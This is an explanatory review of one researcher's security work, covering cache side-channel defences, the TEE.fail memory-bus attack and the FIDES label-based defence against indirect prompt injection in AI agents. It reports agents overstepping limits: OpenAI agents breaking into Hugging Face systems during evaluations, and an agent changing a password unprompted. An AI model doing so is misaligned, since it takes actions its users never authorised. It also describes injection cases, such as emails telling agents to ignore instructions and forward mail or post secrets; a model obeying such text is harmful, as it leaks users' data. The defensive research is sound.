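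*Strong and Efficient Cache Side-Channel Protection using Hardware Transactional Memory*, by Gruss, Lettner and colleagues, presented Cloak, a defence against cache side-channel attacks, in 2017. Costa was the last of the paper's six authors. Cloak uses a feature of some Intel processors that runs a block of code as a single all-or-nothing transaction. The processor cancels the transaction if any of the data involved drops out of the cache. Cloak first loads everything sensitive into the cache, whether or not the program will need it, and then runs the code. Either every access comes from the cache, so the attacker can't tell one from another, or the processor stops the transaction and undoes it.

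In tests on a vulnerable version of AES encryption, the telltale pattern disappeared. The protected code ran 0.8% faster than the original when not under attack, but one type of attack cut its speed to 0.06% of normal. Gruss and colleagues considered this acceptable because the attacker has to tie up a processor core throughout. A machine-learning program in an SGX enclave had much more data to protect and took 79% to 248% longer.

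Cloak covers only the cache and similar memory effects, not power consumption or other shared parts of the processor. The sensitive data also has to fit in the cache, and programmers have to adapt their code by hand. Zhang, Bond and Zhang called that work "tedious and error-prone" and built a compiler, Cape, to do it automatically. By 2024 Costa's group was trying a broader approach that gives each customer's virtual machine its own caches and portion of memory, so that there is less to observe. Fournet's slides list five people on that project, not including Costa.

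Physical attacks are a bigger problem for anyone who distrusts the cloud company. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. CyberInsider put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. The attack works because the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An attacker who learns which bytes stand for which values can build a dictionary to read the memory.

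The researchers used this method to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. According to The Hacker News (2025), this worked even though the library's code was written to resist timing attacks and the machine had an additional AMD protection switched on. SC Media reported that the attack could also obtain attestation keys, which let an attacker sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist.

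According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), two earlier attacks of this kind, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on its third-generation Xeon server chips. Howard and colleagues had tested CCF on that generation. The TEE.fail attack extended the method to newer chips. In a conference poster about the attack, also titled *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) link it to the industry's move from enclaves on PC chips to whole virtual machines on server chips, which significantly changed the underlying hardware.

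Intel says that such attacks remain out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix. A good deal of protection remains, because an administrator working remotely, or a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor, can't attach a device to the memory. When TEE.fail came out, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

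But a cloud company has physical control of its machines, and Schuster and colleagues had assumed a stronger attacker than Intel does. Their threat model allowed the operator to probe data after it left the processor, but excluded opening the processor, side channels, fault injection, traffic analysis and denial of service. TEE.fail leaves the processor closed and probes data on its way to memory, although it is sometimes called a side-channel attack. On the affected chips, VC3 would therefore arguably fail to stop an attack that its own threat model covers. The provider's second signature would still expose an outsider who had stolen a key from a processor bought elsewhere, but it would be little help against a thief who works in the data centre.

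CCF is exposed in a similar way, because a node receives the key to the ledger once it has passed attestation. By default the members must also vote to admit it, but a forged attestation report would look genuine to them. The 2019 report covers corrupt nodes and stolen keys. The ledger holds signed evidence of what each node did, so the others can prove which one misbehaved. This helps protect integrity but does much less for confidentiality, because an attacker can copy data from the memory bus without leaving signed evidence.

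## Controlling what AI agents do with untrusted data

In an indirect prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The language model receives the employee's request and the email as one stream of text, so it may follow the instructions in the email.

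Most defences only make the attack less likely to work. Developers train the model to ignore instructions in data, or add a filter for suspicious text. Costa and colleagues argue that businesses such as banks and hospitals need a firmer guarantee. Asking a person to confirm every action doesn't provide one, because people get tired of the questions and start clicking yes. They propose a deterministic check instead, which runs in ordinary code outside the model and always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

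*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026), a follow-up with Costa as third of eight authors, cites a 2025 study of attackers who adapt to the defence they face. Those attackers beat one combination of two defences every time and 12 others about as easily. Models have improved since. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim et al., 2026) cites an OpenAI report that GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a production model from four months earlier. But even a low failure rate is a problem for a company whose agent reads thousands of emails from strangers.

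### Labels and checks

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues presented in May 2025, uses information-flow control. It attaches integrity and confidentiality labels to data and allows an action only if the labels satisfy a policy. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. Anything derived from two pieces of data gets the stricter label of each kind:

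trusted combined with untrusted = untrusted

{Ann, Ben, Carol} ∩ {Ben, Carol, Dan} = {Ben, Carol}

Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels with the policy for that tool. A consequential action, such as a payment, can go ahead only if the agent chose it without having seen untrusted data. A tool that sends information out can run only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The tested version allows an agent to send an email if either condition is met. An agent that has seen no untrusted data may send a confidential file to someone without access to it, on the assumption that the user wants this. Once the agent has read untrusted data, it may send people only what they are already allowed to see.

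Vigilante, the worm detector, also marks data from outside and refuses dangerous uses of it. Costa and colleagues don't cite Vigilante in the FIDES paper, so this comparison isn't their account of where the idea came from. The main difference is how precisely the marks can follow the data. Vigilante can track individual bytes because a copy instruction moves particular bytes from one place to another. A language model mixes all its inputs, and there is no reliable way to tell which of them shaped an answer.

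FIDES therefore gives the model's output the combined label of all its input. Once the input includes an email from a stranger, all the model's output is labeled untrusted, and the agent can no longer make a payment, even if the email was harmless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and others, calls tracking labels through language models an open problem.

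### Hiding text from the planning model

FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. If a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool without seeing the data. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the basic pattern in 2023. FIDES refines it by hiding only the data that would change the label, so the planning model can still see the rest.

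When a model has to read the hidden text, the planning model can query a second, isolated model. The second model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable. The planning model can limit the answer to a fixed form, such as true or false. It can also read any variable directly, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to check the top three emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, create the calendar event. An email might propose a meeting on Friday at 3pm with Alice and Charlie.

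1. The planning model calls the email tool, and FIDES puts the emails in a variable.
2. The planning model asks the isolated model whether they contain a meeting request, and permits only true or false.
3. It opens the answer and sees "true". If the answer were "false", it would stop here.
4. It asks the isolated model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable, which it doesn't open.
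5. It calls the calendar tool with that variable.

The basic policy would forbid step 5, because the answer in step 3 is untrusted. Costa and colleagues suggest relaxing the policy for true-or-false answers, because a single bit is unlikely to carry an attack. The sender can still manipulate the isolated model into answering "true" and choose the details of the meeting, which could put a bogus appointment in the calendar. But the sender can't get the planning model to forward the mailbox, because that model never receives the email.

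### What happened in AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. They used GPT-4o and an attack in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has.

The basic agent, which puts everything it reads into one conversation, allowed 152 injections to succeed. The best of the earlier defences, which discards unneeded tools at the start of a task, allowed 20. No injection succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on, but 21 did with them off, because nothing then stopped the planning model from opening a variable and acting on its contents.

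Once the basic agent had the same checks, no attack succeeded against it either. The checks guarantee safety, while the variables let the agent do more work without failing the checks.

The result of zero successful attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels fitted the test perfectly. They also didn't count attacks that only changed the wording of an answer, for example by planting a travel recommendation. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often real developers would label fields correctly.

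The table gives the share of user tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks, GPT-4o | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, with checks, GPT-4o | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks, GPT-4o | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| FIDES, with checks, o1 | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

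Averaged over the four settings, FIDES with GPT-4o completed about 50% of tasks. That was about 8 percentage points more than the basic agent with the same checks, but less than the unprotected agent's 84%.

FIDES did worse than the basic agent in the travel setting. Many travel tasks use tools that the policy allows even after the agent has read untrusted data, so hiding the data brought little benefit, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled them better and raised FIDES's average advantage over the basic agent with checks to 16 points.

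The tested version left out the restricted answers used in the meeting example. Costa and colleagues considered them unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, but in more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks the agent's next step depends on the content of the data. To choose that step, the agent had to open the whole variable, and the policy then blocked most consequential actions. Restricted answers might have let the agent complete some of these tasks. They wouldn't help where the user asks the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file, which is what the policy is meant to prevent.

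### Prudentia and the cost of asking

In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues argued that comparisons like this are unfair to protected agents. In practice, agents such as GitHub Copilot already ask a person before they do anything consequential. Benchmarks ignore those interruptions when they score an unprotected agent, but treat every action that a protected agent can't take alone as a failure. Kolluri and colleagues proposed counting the approvals:

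TCR@*k* = tasks completed with at most *k* approvals ÷ all tasks

TCR stands for "task completion rate", and TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent finishes without any approval. They also count the approvals across all completed tasks.

Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES. It gives the planning model the labels and policies so that the model can avoid actions that would need approval, and it makes the model justify opening a variable. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse, or vouch for, a piece of data. If an email lists ten chores that each need a consequential action, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

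| Model | Finished without approval: FIDES | Finished without approval: Prudentia | Total approvals: FIDES | Total approvals: Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

These are averages over five runs of AgentDojo. Prudentia clearly helped the three reasoning models but made GPT-4o worse, so the method needs a model that can plan around the rules. Prudentia is also more expensive, averaging 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task with GPT-4o, depending on the setting, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES.

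Prudentia also stopped every attack on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, and needed no approvals. This test was easier for Prudentia because the agent only had to comment on or upvote a post, and neither task depends on reading untrusted text.

In counting approvals, Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve legitimate actions and reject attacks. A mistaken endorsement could do more harm than a mistaken approval, because the agent would treat any instruction hidden in the endorsed email as trusted. The researchers leave the design of the approval screens to future work.

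Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, criticise this kind of system for giving users little control. They note that FIDES has policies fixed by its design, while Prudentia lets users override its policies. In the label-based systems they surveyed, users could often label their own requests but not outside data or tools.

### From paper to product

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. One report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a public comment. Even if the model reads the file, the contents carry a "private" label, so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

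The framework's weakest point is that it treats a tool's output as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label the tool. This can create a security hole that nobody notices. Microsoft lists this among the current limitations and asks developers whether they would prefer a stricter default.

Microsoft's undated documentation also calls the feature experimental and describes it as a complement to other precautions. Undated release notes in Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* mention FIDES "replay-provenance hooks" in version 1.26 of the core package. FIDES first shipped in version 1.3, so development has evidently continued, but it is unclear whether the feature is still experimental.

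*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) tested two configurations of the framework's version of FIDES on newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It left out AgentDojo because frontier models now resist its standard injections without a defence. The 152 successful injections against GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to how current models would do on the same test, though adaptive attacks are harder to resist.

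On AgentThreatBench, at most 3.3% of attacks got past FIDES under ordinary prompts, but 5% to 31% did when the prompts encouraged the model to follow embedded instructions. On a second benchmark of office workflows, FIDES completed 36% to 46% of tasks and let through 26% to 35% of attacks. APPA, built by the researchers who ran the comparison, completed 87% to 91% of tasks and let through no attacks.

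Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and acknowledge that these omitted several of the office benchmark's rules, such as exactly who may receive a document. In AgentThreatBench, one configuration left the path from the agent's memory to the user unchecked, and 103 of 150 attacks on the memory succeeded under the encouraging prompts. The results are better evidence about incomplete policies than about the checks themselves, but developers will also write incomplete policies in practice.

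APPA is designed to let an agent continue after a check fails. It can create a temporary copy of the conversation to read an untrusted page, accept only values in a fixed form from that copy, and then discard the copy. It also shows the agent which approved steps could make a blocked action acceptable.

CaMeL, another alternative, separates planning from data processing more strictly. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), it uses an interpreter to track which values depend on which others and checks policies when the agent calls a tool. Kolluri and colleagues point out that a CaMeL plan can't change in response to what the tools return, whereas FIDES can open a variable and continue under the resulting restrictions.

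Better design may not recover all the usefulness lost to enforcement. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how the arrangement of agents and tools affects this loss. Balancing direct communication with isolation helped up to a point. The researchers plan to look next for safe ways to relax confidentiality labels.

### What gets past correct labels

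Even with correct labels, FIDES can leak information through its choice of actions. If an agent books a meeting only when a confidential file mentions a merger, anyone who can see the calendar learns something about the file. FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which covers data the agent passes along directly but not what an observer can infer from the sequence of tool calls. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would essentially stop an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

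Shim and colleagues demonstrate a related leak in other privacy defences. An attacker gives an agent a shared page of true and false claims about someone's health and asks it to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the remaining entries reveal which claims are true. They didn't test FIDES, and they wrongly say that the language model enforces its policies.

An email can also trick the isolated model into writing an empty or misleading summary, which the agent then sends to the manager as requested. A stricter policy could block the agent from sending anything derived from untrusted text, but then the agent couldn't summarise a stranger's email for anyone else.

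The biggest assumption in FIDES is that the planning model is trustworthy. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planning model classified a large payment as suspicious without opening its description, and changed the password. FIDES allowed the change because the model had processed no untrusted data, and the same policy would allow a mistaken payment.

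*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model itself as untrusted, whether the danger comes from an attacker, an error or the model's own aims. It discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No outside attacker was directing them, so a check for untrusted text wouldn't necessarily have stopped them.

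Kolluri and colleagues say their work covers only security, not other model errors. Neither agent paper discusses the wider risks of AI or explains why Costa moved from cloud security to agents. Both are joint work, so their case for deterministic checks is the authors' shared position, not a statement of Costa's personal views.
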